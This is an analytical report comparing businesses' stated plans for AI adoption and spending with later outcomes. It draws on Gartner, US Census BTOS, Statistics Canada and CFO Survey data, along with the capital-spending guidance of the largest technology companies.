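Adding only half of the planned rise to current use would have given more accurate forecasts than the plans themselves in Gartner's three one-year tests. The forecasts would have been 14.5%, 25.5% and 38%, against outcomes of 14%, 19% and 37%. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, and three cases are very few. Like the corrections that Levine and Eisner fitted to investment plans, the rule still needs to be tested on a year that wasn't used to choose it.

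### A prediction to check in 2027

In the survey that Gartner published in August 2026, 34% of respondents planned to deploy agents within 12 months. Added to the 37% already using them, that would bring use to 71% by about mid-2027. Gartner's 2025 figures implied 81% by the same date, with 17% of respondents already using agents and another 64% planning to deploy them within 24 months.

The plans will prove more accurate than a no-change forecast if more than 54% of organisations in Gartner's next survey have deployed agents. If organisations achieve the same share of the expected rise as in the previous year, deployment will reach about 53%, just below that threshold.

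Companies may also drop some of the agents they already have. Gartner advises them to end any AI investment that doesn't show business value within 90 days, and only 13% of its respondents reported significant value from AI tools so far. Suppliers could raise the figure by adding agents to software that companies already use.

A fair check of the 71% forecast for 2027 requires Gartner to ask again about agents that organisations have deployed. In May and June 2025, 17% of technology executives reported deployed agents. Another Gartner survey in the same months found that 75% of IT application leaders were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one (Gartner, 2025). By this looser measure, adoption had already passed 71% in 2025.

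## How accurate have official surveys of expected AI use been?

In Gartner's surveys, AI use rose by at most about half as much as respondents had planned. The BTOS allows a better test, because the US Census Bureau asks the same population of businesses whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in six months. With its data, analysts don't have to decide whether a pilot counts as use or how soon "short-term planning" should lead to use.

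Each round of the survey goes to about 200,000 businesses. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) reported that about 16% of them replied in the first months of the AI questions. They noted that later rounds would show whether businesses' expectations came true.

### First too high, then too low

In July 2026, Highfill and Samuels published the most thorough comparison of expected and actual AI use so far, which covers 2023 to 2026 industry by industry. AI use at first grew more slowly than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and most recently about as fast as expected.

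The published national figures show how large the errors were. In the table, "later use" is the figure about six months after the survey.

| Survey period ending | Use | Expected use | Later use | Survey's error | No-change error | Share of the expected rise that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.8–5.4% | 0.9–1.5 too high | 1.1–1.7 | 42–65% |
| 7 April 2024 | 4.8% | 6.8% | about 5.7% | 1.1 too high | 0.9 | 45% |
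| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | about 21.3% | 20.6% | 0.7 too high | 3.3 | about 80% |
| 5 April 2026 | 19.8% | at most about 23% | 24.6% | at least 1.6 too low | 4.8 | at least 150% |

The first row gives a range because the two closest published figures differ. Bonney and colleagues put use at 5.4% in late February 2024, while a later poster with the same title by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues shows 4.8% in early April. The survey was more accurate than a forecast of no change if measured against the February figure, but less accurate if measured against the April one.

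For the second row, Allen reports that use rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was about 5.7% in September 2024. Businesses had expected 6.8% by early October 2024, so the survey was slightly less accurate than a forecast of no change.

In finance and insurance, AI use rose later than businesses expected, but then went well above the level they had expected. In Bonney and colleagues' early results, 6.9% of businesses in the sector used AI and 10.2% expected to within six months. Allen's growth figures imply that only about 7.3% were using it in September 2024. A year later, the share was about 16.6%.

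### Forecasting the turning point

Expectations gave a useful early signal of when growth in AI use would speed up. Nathan Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, plotted actual use against businesses' expectations from six months earlier. In August 2024 the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to rise, while actual use continued on its previous trend. At the start of 2025, actual use also began to rise faster.

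An analyst extending the trend in actual use would have missed this change. Businesses' expectations were also about right on the level of use. At the start of 2025, around 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen finds that actual use at the end of June was in line with that.

But this is only one turning point, and Goldschlag identified it afterwards. It would have been harder to recognise in autumn 2024, because expected use had been too high for a year and the figures were noisy enough for measured use to drop from 5.4% to 4.8% in about six weeks. An analyst used to discounting businesses' expectations might well have dismissed the increase too.

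### An example with dates 26 weeks apart

The third row of the table is the cleanest test, because the question stayed the same and the two survey periods ended exactly 26 weeks apart. In the period ending 16 November 2025, 17.3% of businesses had used AI. Goldschlag puts the increase they expected over the next six months at about 4 percentage points, which gives expected use of about 21.3%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census Bureau's results, gives 20.6% for the period ending 17 May 2026. So

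survey's error = 21.3 − 20.6 = 0.7 points,

no-change error = 20.6 − 17.3 = 3.3 points,

share of the expected rise that happened = 3.3 ÷ 4 = 83%.

Because Goldschlag rounded the expected increase, the true share could be between 73% and 94%. Across that range, the survey was much more accurate than a forecast of no change.

Random variation between survey rounds affects the result more than rounding does. The Census Bureau divides its sample into six panels and surveys each one every 12 weeks, so the panel that answered in mid-November would have been due again after 24 weeks, not 26. In that round, for the period ending 3 May, 19.5% of businesses had used AI. Using this figure instead of the one from two weeks later would reduce the share of the expected rise that occurred to 55%.

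Averaging several survey rounds gives a more reliable answer, and by that measure businesses' expectations in late 2025 were almost exactly right. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts expected use at about 21% on average in the last four surveys of 2025. Actual use averaged 17.5% in those surveys and 20.9% in the four surveys 26 weeks later.

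Businesses' next expectations were too low. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of businesses expecting to use AI in six months stayed between 20% and 23%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. For businesses surveyed in early April, even the top of that range meant a rise of only about 3 points by early October. Use rose by 4.8 points, to 24.6%. The survey was still much closer than a forecast of no change, but a company that used it to plan computing capacity would have built too little.

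Two sets of expectations are harder to check because the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use before the six months they covered were over. In the last four surveys before the November 2025 change, about 10% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services, and 14% expected to be doing so within six months. The bureau then stopped asking about that use, so nobody can know whether the 14% figure was right.

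The second change came in October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference so far. Measured use was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Expectations reported from mid-April 2026 onwards can therefore probably be compared with answers to the new question, though with less confidence than before.

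### Is an average error of two points small?

The average error in Highfill and Samuels' comparison was within 2 percentage points. For most of the period they studied, between 4% and 10% of businesses used AI, so an error of 2 points was equal to between a fifth and half of that share. The same error would be small today, when about a quarter of businesses use AI.

AI use also rose by only about 1.5 points every six months between September 2023 and September 2025, so a survey forecast within 2 points of actual use wasn't necessarily more accurate than a forecast of no change in those years.

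The standard for accuracy is different for individual industries, where AI use can change much faster. In finance and insurance, AI use rose by 9.3 percentage points in the year to September 2025, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 4 to 5 points over an average six months. An error of 2 points would have been good for that industry but poor for construction, where only 1.4% of businesses used AI in the early surveys.

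Sampling error alone can also account for much of an industry's apparent mistake. According to Goldschlag, the standard error for a sector is between 1 and 3 points. If it is 2 points for both expected and later use, the standard error of the difference is

√(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points.

With errors that large, even if businesses predicted perfectly, their predictions would often look wrong by 2 points or more in a single comparison. Averaging the six or so surveys in a quarter would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points.

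TechInformed reports the paper's finding that businesses in finance and professional services underestimated how much their AI use would grow between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In finance, about 30% of businesses used AI at the end of 2025, and that share was expected to rise by roughly 3 points. The Census Bureau's figure for early May 2026 was 33.9%, so the underestimate was about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

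### Did businesses get better at predicting?

Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve. As businesses gained experience with AI, they may have become better at judging where they could use it. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, which published the paper, says a longer data series is needed to confirm the trend.

The national figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well: forecasts may have improved in late 2025 because adoption sped up until it matched what businesses had been expecting all along. In the four tests in the table, businesses expected use to rise by between 2 and 4 points in six months. Actual rises varied more, from about 1 point in 2024 to nearly 5 in 2026. If businesses had learned nothing and had always expected a rise of 3 points, their forecasts would have been too high in 2023 and 2024, very close in November 2025 (20.3% forecast, 20.6% actual)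 and too low in April 2026 (22.8% forecast, 24.6% actual).

If respondents had learned to predict AI use, their errors should have stayed small. The large error for October 2026, which came after the paper was published, is evidence that they hadn't learned, but one error doesn't rule it out. AI became much more capable during 2026, and even an experienced manager might not have foreseen how many colleagues would start using it.

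The turning point of August 2024 is better evidence that businesses knew something about their future AI use. They raised their expectations before use sped up, which they would not have done if they had always expected the same rise.

### Why the BTOS did better than Gartner's surveys

Since late 2025, expectations in the BTOS have come much closer to the outcome than those in Gartner's survey of technology executives, in which the use of AI agents rose by 20 points instead of the planned 42. Part of the difference is probably that Gartner's question is about what a chief information officer's department intends to do, while the BTOS question is about what will probably happen.

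BTOS respondents also differ in that most work at small businesses, where one person may know about all the AI the company uses and be able to buy a subscription the same day. In a large organisation, more things can delay a plan.

The BTOS also counts any use of AI, so a business that expects to use AI can meet that expectation by using a chatbot once and still be years away from what Gartner calls deployment. Accurate forecasts of whether a business will use AI at all are therefore weak evidence of how well executives predict use at scale.

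Larger businesses correctly expected faster growth in AI use. In the early surveys, businesses with at least 250 employees expected their AI use rate to rise from 7.2% to 11.0%, while those with one to four employees expected a rise from 5.5% to 7.0%. The Census Bureau found that between December 2025 and May 2026, use increased among businesses with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Willison's six-survey average for the largest group rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% by October 2026.

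### The businesses that didn't know

The BTOS counts a business as expecting to use AI only if it answers yes to the question about the next six months. Bonney and colleagues show what this leaves out by comparing each business's answer to that question with its answer about current use.

| Answer about the next six months | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|
| Yes, and already using AI | 3.4% |
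| Yes, but not using AI now | 2.8% |
| Yes, but unsure whether it uses AI now | about 0.3% |
| Don't know | 22.9% |
| No | about 70.6% |

In total, about 6.5% of businesses expected to use AI, compared with about 5.0% using it at the time. Nearly twice as many businesses expected to start as this 1.5-point rise suggests, because the rise also reflects current users who did not expect to continue. Of current users, 14.5% answered no and another 17.6% didn't know.

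Enough businesses were uncertain that their later use of AI could determine whether the forecast was too high or too low. If one in ten of them had been using AI six months later, they would have added 2.3 percentage points to the total, more than the entire expected rise. Use fell short of expectations in 2024, so either very few of the uncertain businesses started using AI or many of those that expected to start did not, but the published totals cannot show which.

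An analyst could instead drop the uncertain businesses and calculate the rates among those that gave a definite answer. For late February 2024, this raises current use from 5.4% to 6.0% and expected use from 6.6% to 8.6%, so the expected increase grows from 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. If about one in ten businesses was still unsure about its current use that September, actual use calculated the same way would have been around 6.3%. Dropping the uncertain answers would therefore have made the forecast less accurate, at least in that period.

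Some respondents answered "don't know" because they didn't know what their company had decided. Businesses that were unsure whether they used AI, but expected to be using it in six months, had 150 employees on average, compared with 34 for current users. When the Census Bureau tested the questions, some respondents in finance or accounting roles were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans. A respondent at a large company may therefore answer "don't know" even when the company has already set a budget and start date for an AI project.

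### How much growth did businesses expect in 2023?

Accounts of Highfill and Samuels' paper appear to contradict the Census Bureau's early figures. The bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* reported in late 2023 that 6.5% of businesses planned to use AI in the next six months. An increase from 3.8% to 6.5% would be growth of 71%, but according to TechInformed's account of Highfill and Samuels' paper, businesses expected growth of just over a quarter.

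A difference between percentages and percentage points cannot explain this, since the expected rise in the national figures was 2.7 points. The treatment of uncertain businesses cannot explain it either, because dropping them makes expected growth larger. In the February 2024 figures, expected growth was 43% with them dropped and 22% with them counted.

The most likely explanation is that the paper combines industries differently. Highfill and Samuels use industry-level figures, and some of the industries with the highest AI use expected relatively little further growth. In Bonney and colleagues' results, the information sector expected its AI use to rise from 18.1% to 21.5%, a 19% increase, and educational services expected an increase of about 11%. An average that gave these sectors more weight than their share of businesses would start higher and grow more slowly. Highfill and Samuels'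 figure for the second quarter of 2026, just over 21%, also differs slightly from the 20.4% average of the published national figures.

In both sets of numbers, AI use grew less than businesses expected. In the trade-press account, it grew by 14% when businesses expected more than 25%, so at most 56% of the expected growth happened. In the national figures, the share was between 42% and 65%. The Census Bureau's 6.5% is the right figure, though, for how many US businesses expected to use AI.

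### Did AI do what its adopters wanted?

Highfill and Samuels also compared the motives businesses gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with their industries' later productivity and costs, to see whether early adopters got what they wanted. Productivity tended to grow faster in industries where businesses used AI to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where they used it to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show whether the businesses that adopted AI achieved their own goals.

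The central banks' survey of nearly 6,000 executives will allow a more direct test. Nine in ten told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected their company's employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected AI to increase employment at their companies by 0.5%. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the predictions can be checked around the end of 2028.

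### Canada: above plan or below it?

Statistics Canada has asked businesses twice about their plans to use AI and three times about their use of it. Whether adoption exceeded the plans depends on whether the businesses that planned to use AI included some that already did. Bryan, Sood and Johnston (2025) say in a footnote to *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* that this group may have included existing users.

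| Plans surveyed | Use at the time | Planned to use AI | Later use | If plans include current users | If plans are all additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 1.6 points too low | 4.5 points too high |
| Summer 2025 | 12.2% | 14.5% | 19.2% | 4.7 points too low | 7.5 points too high |

On the first reading, adoption rose more than businesses had expected in both years. In 2025–26 it rose by 7 points, three times the expected increase. On the second reading, 58% of the expected rise happened in the first year and 48% in the second, which is close to the result for Gartner's surveys.

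The industry figures support the first reading. Among information and cultural businesses, 35.6% reported in the second quarter of 2025 that they had used AI in the past year, and that summer 38.6% planned to use it in the next year. If the planners were all new users, about 74% of the industry would have been using AI by mid-2026, which is hard to believe when the national rate was 19.2%. In professional services, fewer businesses planned to use AI (26.3%) than had already used it (31.7%). So many businesses are unlikely to have intended to stop using it. Some probably thought the question was about new projects and answered no because they had none.

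In finance and insurance, adoption exceeded the 2024 plans whether or not the businesses planning to use AI included existing users. In the second quarter of 2024, 10.9% of these businesses had used AI, and that summer 17.9% planned to. Even if none of the planners were existing users, the two shares add up to an expected use of 28.8%. A year later, 30.6% had used AI. AI use among American finance businesses also surged between 2024 and 2025, well beyond their earlier expectations.

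| Canadian industry | Used AI, second quarter of 2024 | Planned to, summer 2024 | Used AI, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and cultural industries | 20.9% | 29.7% | 35.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 10.9% | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 13.7% | 24.6% | 31.7% |

These three industries have the highest AI use, so they are not typical. Plans in other industries were erratic. The share of businesses planning to use AI fell from 13.1% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025 in manufacturing, and from 12.2% to 7.8% in wholesale trade. Businesses may have lost interest, or the mix of businesses that replied may have changed.

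The dates don't match exactly either. In July and early August 2025, businesses gave their plans for the next 12 months. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) places the follow-up survey between early April and early May 2026, about three months before that period ended. If adoption did exceed the plans, the early follow-up makes that more impressive. But the follow-up covered any use in the previous 12 months, so it also counted businesses that had tried AI and stopped, some of them before they gave their plans.

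As in the United States, many Canadian businesses were uncertain whether they would use AI over the next year (18.9% in summer 2025). If the 14.5% that planned to use AI included current users and all of them followed through, adoption by a quarter of the uncertain businesses would have been enough to raise use to 19.2%. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2024) warns against direct comparisons between quarters, so a single year's result is weak evidence of the survey's accuracy.

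### Britain: two official answers

The plans reported by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) can't be checked for accuracy, for the same reason. If businesses had carried out every plan they reported in late December 2025, between 25% and 40% of them could have been using AI, depending on how many of the businesses with plans already used it. To make a check possible, the ONS would need to report the plans of non-users separately.

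The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* asked organisations in which areas they planned to invest in AI over the next 12 months, a question that doesn't produce a forecast of adoption. The survey's 2026 edition, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), also covers the share of staff that businesses expect to use AI. Researchers could use later editions to compare that share with the share who do.

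In Britain, the accuracy of an older official projection depends on which measure of AI adoption is used. Capital Economics and DCMS's *AI Activity in UK Businesses* (2022), a report for the government, set out a central scenario in which the share of businesses using AI would rise from 15.1% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2025. The scenario was economists' projection rather than a total of businesses' own plans. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research Report* put the share at about 17% in 2025, which means only about a fifth of the projected rise had happened. But the ONS figure of 25% for the end of that year would put adoption slightly above the projection.

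## Do spending plans predict AI spending?

Executives might answer questions about AI spending more carefully than questions about AI use, because spending on AI leaves less money for other projects, while saying they expect to use it commits them to almost nothing. But even budgeted plans can change quickly, as technology budgets did in the 2009 recession.

### Technology budgets in the 2009 recession

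Between 15 September and 15 December 2008, Gartner asked 1,527 chief information officers about their budgets for 2009. The survey opened on the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, so respondents knew that a financial crisis was under way. They still planned to increase their budgets by an average of 0.16%. A third planned no change, 46% planned a slight increase and 21% planned a cut.

Budgets actually fell by 8.1% in 2009, as Gartner reported after its next survey. Chief information officers had gone through several rounds of cuts, which took their budgets back to roughly the level of 2005. The realisation ratio was

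(100 − 8.1) ÷ (100 + 0.16) = 0.92.

An 8% error in the level of spending is not large for an investment survey, but the plans did not predict the fall. They were 8.3 points too high, slightly worse than a no-change forecast, which would have been 8.1 points too high. The large sample did not prevent this error, because the recession hit most of these organisations at once.

An outside forecaster did somewhat better. In January 2009 the research firm Forrester predicted that IT spending would fall by 3%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner predicts no rise in IT spending this year* (2009). Surveying managers again produced a more accurate figure. CBS News reported that when Gartner surveyed 900 chief information officers in the first quarter of 2009, 46% had revised their budgets, nearly all downwards, and the average plan was now a 4.7% cut. This reduced the error from 8.3 percentage points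 to 3.4, but further cuts followed.

Plans held up well the following year. Chief information officers planned to increase their budgets by 1.3% in 2010, and in the middle of that year more than 500 of them expected an increase of 1.1%, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *CIOs Are Paying for Capital Expenditure Upgrades by Cutting Operating Budgets* (2010). But budgets that barely change are easy to predict, and a forecast of no change would have been only about one point off.

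### What finance chiefs expect to spend on AI

Between November 2025 and January 2026, 734 executives answered the CFO Survey's questions about AI. Their answers are the best available record of what ordinary American companies plan to spend on AI. The share of companies investing in AI is expected to rise from 59% in 2025 to 85% in 2026, mostly because more small companies plan to invest. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* that 80% of large companies had already invested in 2025, compared with around half of small ones.

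If the next survey finds that more than 72% of companies spent money on AI in 2026, companies' plans will have predicted that share more accurately than a no-change forecast. The figures in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) show that the amounts companies spend are much harder to forecast.

| AI spending per company | 2025, reported | 2026, expected |
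|---|---|---|
| Median | $2,000 | $35,000 |
| Exceeded by a quarter of companies | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Exceeded by a tenth of companies | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Mean | $5.8 million | $8.3 million |
| Standard deviation | $115 million | $154 million |

These answers support two very different forecasts of growth. The median, which describes a typical company just starting to pay for AI, rises more than seventeenfold. The mean, which determines total spending and depends on a few very large budgets, rises by 44%.

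The mean and standard deviation are enough to work out how large the biggest budget must be. Suppose an analyst picks a planned dollar at random, instead of a company, and looks up the budget it belongs to. The average size of that budget, in millions of dollars, is

mean + (standard deviation)² ÷ mean = 8.3 + 153.5² ÷ 8.3 ≈ 2,850.

The largest budget must be at least as large as this average, so one company in the sample planned to spend about $2.8 billion or more. The 700 companies that gave an amount planned to spend $5.8 billion in total, so that company accounted for roughly half of the total or more.

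Neither the median nor the mean is a safe basis for a forecast of total spending. Multiplying the median by 700 gives $24.5 million, less than half of one percent of what the companies planned. The mean gives the right total for the sample, but its standard error is

$153.5 million ÷ √700 = $5.8 million,

or 70% of the mean itself. If the largest respondent had not replied, the mean would have been about $4.2 million at most. And if that company spends 20% less than it planned, the total will fall by about $570 million, which is what 16,000 median companies planned to spend.

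Weighting the answers doesn't solve this. Baslandze and colleagues weight their sample to match the American economy across four broad sectors and three size classes. Among large companies, though, the median budget was $300,000 and the biggest was thousands of times higher, so the total still depends on which large companies happened to reply.

Companies have not yet reported their full spending for 2026. A Richmond Fed (2026) news release in March stated that companies "reported increased investment in AI in 2026", but it was summarising plans they had reported the previous winter. The CFO Survey asked about capital investment again in early 2026. About a third of companies intended to invest in buildings and other structures and almost two-thirds in equipment, nearly the same as in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff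 Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). A large increase in AI spending might have raised the share planning to buy equipment, but not necessarily if most of the money was going to things other than equipment.

### Subscriptions and staff time

The Richmond Fed found signs of this in June 2026, when it surveyed more than 250 companies in its district, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina. *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* (Ngo and Waddell, 2026) reports that 83% used AI in at least one business operation. But among companies whose capital investment had grown over the past year, 40% had put none of it into AI and another 30% had put in 1% to 9%.

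The question counted software and the "implementation or maintenance of AI" as capital investment. Even so, Ngo and Waddell think some companies may have recorded their AI spending as an operating cost. A computer services company in South Carolina said that its licences cost little compared with its capital spending, and that its answer left out the considerable time its staff were putting into building AI tools.

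The June survey did not measure how much AI spending takes these forms, but the CFO Survey gives an idea. Baslandze and colleagues found that small companies expected to put 65% of their 2026 AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training, compared with 54% at large companies. Small companies expected to put another 24% into developing their own systems. Accountants may treat in-house development as capital investment or as an operating cost. If only hardware counts as capital investment, a question about capital investment would cover 7% of a small company's AI spending and 13% of a large one's. If in-house development counts too, it would cover 31% and 44%.

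Answers to both kinds of question can leave out staff time. If an engineer already on the payroll works for a month on adapting an AI model, the company has spent a month's salary on AI work, but the finance chief may not think of it as AI spending.

AI spending is also small compared with companies' other spending. About half of the small companies and two-thirds of the large ones expected their AI spending in 2026 to be less than 1% of their capital expenditure. Such a company could double its AI spending without visibly changing its capital budget. So the CFO Survey's good record on overall capital investment doesn't show that its respondents can predict their AI spending.

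Companies in the Richmond Fed's district expected to devote a larger share of their capital investment to AI over the following 12 months. In professional and management services, 45% planned to devote at least 10% of it to AI, including 7% that planned to devote between half and three-quarters. A later survey could check these plans, but the share is hard to forecast because it also depends on how much companies invest in other things. If a company cancels a new building and spends the same amount on AI as before, AI's share still rises.

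### The four largest builders

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta build much of the world's AI infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion on capital investment, 84% of what they spent in the whole of 2024, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their executives give investors a public forecast of the year's spending, known as guidance. The average of financial analysts' own forecasts is called the consensus.

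Analysts' consensus forecasts have been far too low. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) shows that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the largest builders' capital spending to grow by roughly 20%, but it grew by more than 50% in both years. Goldman later put the 2025 growth at 70%, to roughly $400 billion, according to Fortune's *Tech companies may only get half the profit they need*.

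| Year | Analysts' early consensus | Outcome or latest guidance | Outcome ÷ consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | growth of about 20% | growth of more than 50% | at least 1.25 |
| 2025 | growth of about 20% | growth of about 70% | about 1.4 |
| 2026 | $527 billion (December 2025) | $720–740 billion (October 2026) | about 1.4 |

The 2026 figure is less exact than the others because the guidance covers four companies, while Goldman's group may include more, such as Oracle. If it does, the consensus was even further off.

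In 2024 and 2025 the analysts still did better than a no-change forecast, which would have missed all of the growth. For 2025 they would have done even better by assuming that spending would grow at the previous year's rate. For 2026, another year of 70% growth would have meant spending of about $680 billion, much closer to the latest guidance than the analysts' $527 billion. In late 2025, when the companies' quarterly spending was 75% higher than a year earlier, the consensus was that growth would slow to 25% by the end of 2026. Fitzgerald's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 84%. Assuming that last year's growth will repeat works only until the boom ends, and the error would then be larger than that of any forecast in the table.

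Comparing AI spending with earlier investment booms gave a better idea of how high it could go. Goldman calculated that the builders would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, relative to the economy. It concluded that spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, for a total of $727 billion. Goldman meant this as an upper limit, but the companies' guidance is now almost exactly that amount.

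The companies' own forecasts for 2026 were closer than the analysts'. Fitzgerald collected them, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | October ÷ January (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 1.11 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 1.12 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | not comparable |
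| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | |

By January, guidance was already more than $110 billion above the December consensus, but it was still too low, and the ranges were too narrow. Alphabet's October range was entirely above its January range, and the low end of Meta's October range equaled the high end of its January range.

These companies could still spend less than their latest guidance. The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September and would need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last three months of the year to meet it. Meta would have to go from $35 billion in the third quarter to $49–59 billion in the fourth, and Alphabet from $51 billion to at least $63 billion. A few late deliveries could push some of this spending into 2027.

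Microsoft had already lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, according to TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. The spending was only postponed, but a forecast for 2026 will still have been too high.

### How leases change the totals

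Companies can rent data centres instead of buying them, and the type of lease affects how much capital spending they report. Microsoft counts finance leases, which are close to purchases, as capital expenditure, but not operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. In July 2026 it announced that more of its future data centre leases would be operating leases. In *Microsoft*, techstock01 quotes the company's explanation that this change lowered expected capital expenditure for 2026 to about $175 billion and that its investment plans were otherwise the same. An analyst who saw only the lower figure could have mistaken the change in lease type for a cut in investment.

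The other companies' figures have similar gaps. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald includes finance leases when he reports Amazon's quarterly spending. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

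Definitions affect the group totals too. Goldman put the largest builders' spending in the third quarter of 2025 at $106 billion, while Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about $114 billion for his four companies. In July 2026 the data company FactSet estimated the year's spending at close to $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) notes that this figure includes finance leases and customers' prepayments, so part of the apparent jump from the $527 billion expected in December may come from a broader definition.

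Forecasts and reported spending can also cover different 12-month periods. Microsoft spent more than $145 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. That fiscal year ended in June, so only half of it falls in the calendar year that the $170 billion forecast covers.

None of these totals measures AI investment alone. Goldman Sachs notes that the large American companies also invest in things other than AI, and that totals of their spending omit private companies and companies based in Asia. It estimates AI-related investment in 2026 at $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States.

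### Why a survey of typical companies misses this spending

The four builders' planned spending for 2026 is about 21 million times the AI budget of the median company in the CFO Survey. Baslandze and colleagues say they set out to study the typical company, not the few that build large-scale infrastructure.

A bigger random sample would not help much. Suppose a country has a million companies, including the four builders, and a researcher surveys 700 of them at random. The chance of reaching even one of the four is about 0.3%. If the researcher reaches none, the survey misses almost all infrastructure spending. If one of them replies that it plans to spend $200 billion, scaling the sample up to a million companies gives

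$200 billion × (1,000,000 ÷ 700) = $286 trillion,

which is more than twice the world's annual output. Statistical offices usually avoid this problem by surveying all the largest companies and sampling only the rest. The forecast of infrastructure spending then rests on a few companies' answers, and anyone can already read those companies' guidance.

### Guidance and anonymous answers

A finance chief who answers an anonymous survey has nothing to gain by misstating the figure, but also little reason to spend time getting it right. Executives who give guidance can gain by misstating it, but they have more reason to be accurate because investors will hold them to the number. They also know which contracts the company has signed.

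Investors also react to how much companies plan to spend. In July 2026, Microsoft's shares rose 9% after it reported strong results and left its spending plans unchanged. *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) suggests that investors were relieved to see no increase. In October, Amazon's shares fell because its AI spending overshadowed its cloud growth, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon had kept its 2026 spending forecast at $220 billion but told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

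Executives who expect this reaction have a reason to start with a low figure and raise it gradually. But they also have reasons to sound ambitious. A large building programme reassures customers that there will be enough capacity and may discourage competitors. Amazon presented its plans with a forecast that its cloud revenue could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

The companies may have deliberately started low, which would explain the increases of 10% to 12% during 2026, or they may have given their best guess in January and then found more demand than they had foreseen. Three companies in one year are too few to show which explanation is right. A third explanation, based on Levine's distinction between plans and anticipations, could be that January guidance covers mostly projects that companies have already approved, and they approve more as the year goes on.

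### What if finance tightens?

Spending has exceeded early forecasts for three years, but raising next year's figures by the same proportion would be risky. Within a few years, Australia's mining companies went from spending far more than they first expected to spending less than they first expected.

Fitzgerald calculates that the large builders' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. A European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its own AI systems for sale contributed to Alphabet's negative figure.

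All four companies have told investors to expect higher spending next year, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion in 2027 is likely. That would be about $270 billion more than in 2026, over four times their latest annual free cash flow. Unless their income from operations grows very quickly, they will have to borrow much of the difference, and lenders and shareholders will have more influence over whether the plans go ahead.

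In December 2025 Goldman judged that supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite were more likely to limit spending than a shortage of cash. Microsoft's October revision fits the supply explanation because late deliveries caused it. Investors' appetite may depend on profits. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Goldman estimated the largest builders would need annual profits of more than $1 trillion to maintain the returns their investors were used to, compared with expected income of $450 billion for the year. That estimate assumed capital spending would average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. After about $400 billion in 2025 and $730 billion in 2026, spending would have to fall to about $370 billion in 2027 to match that average.

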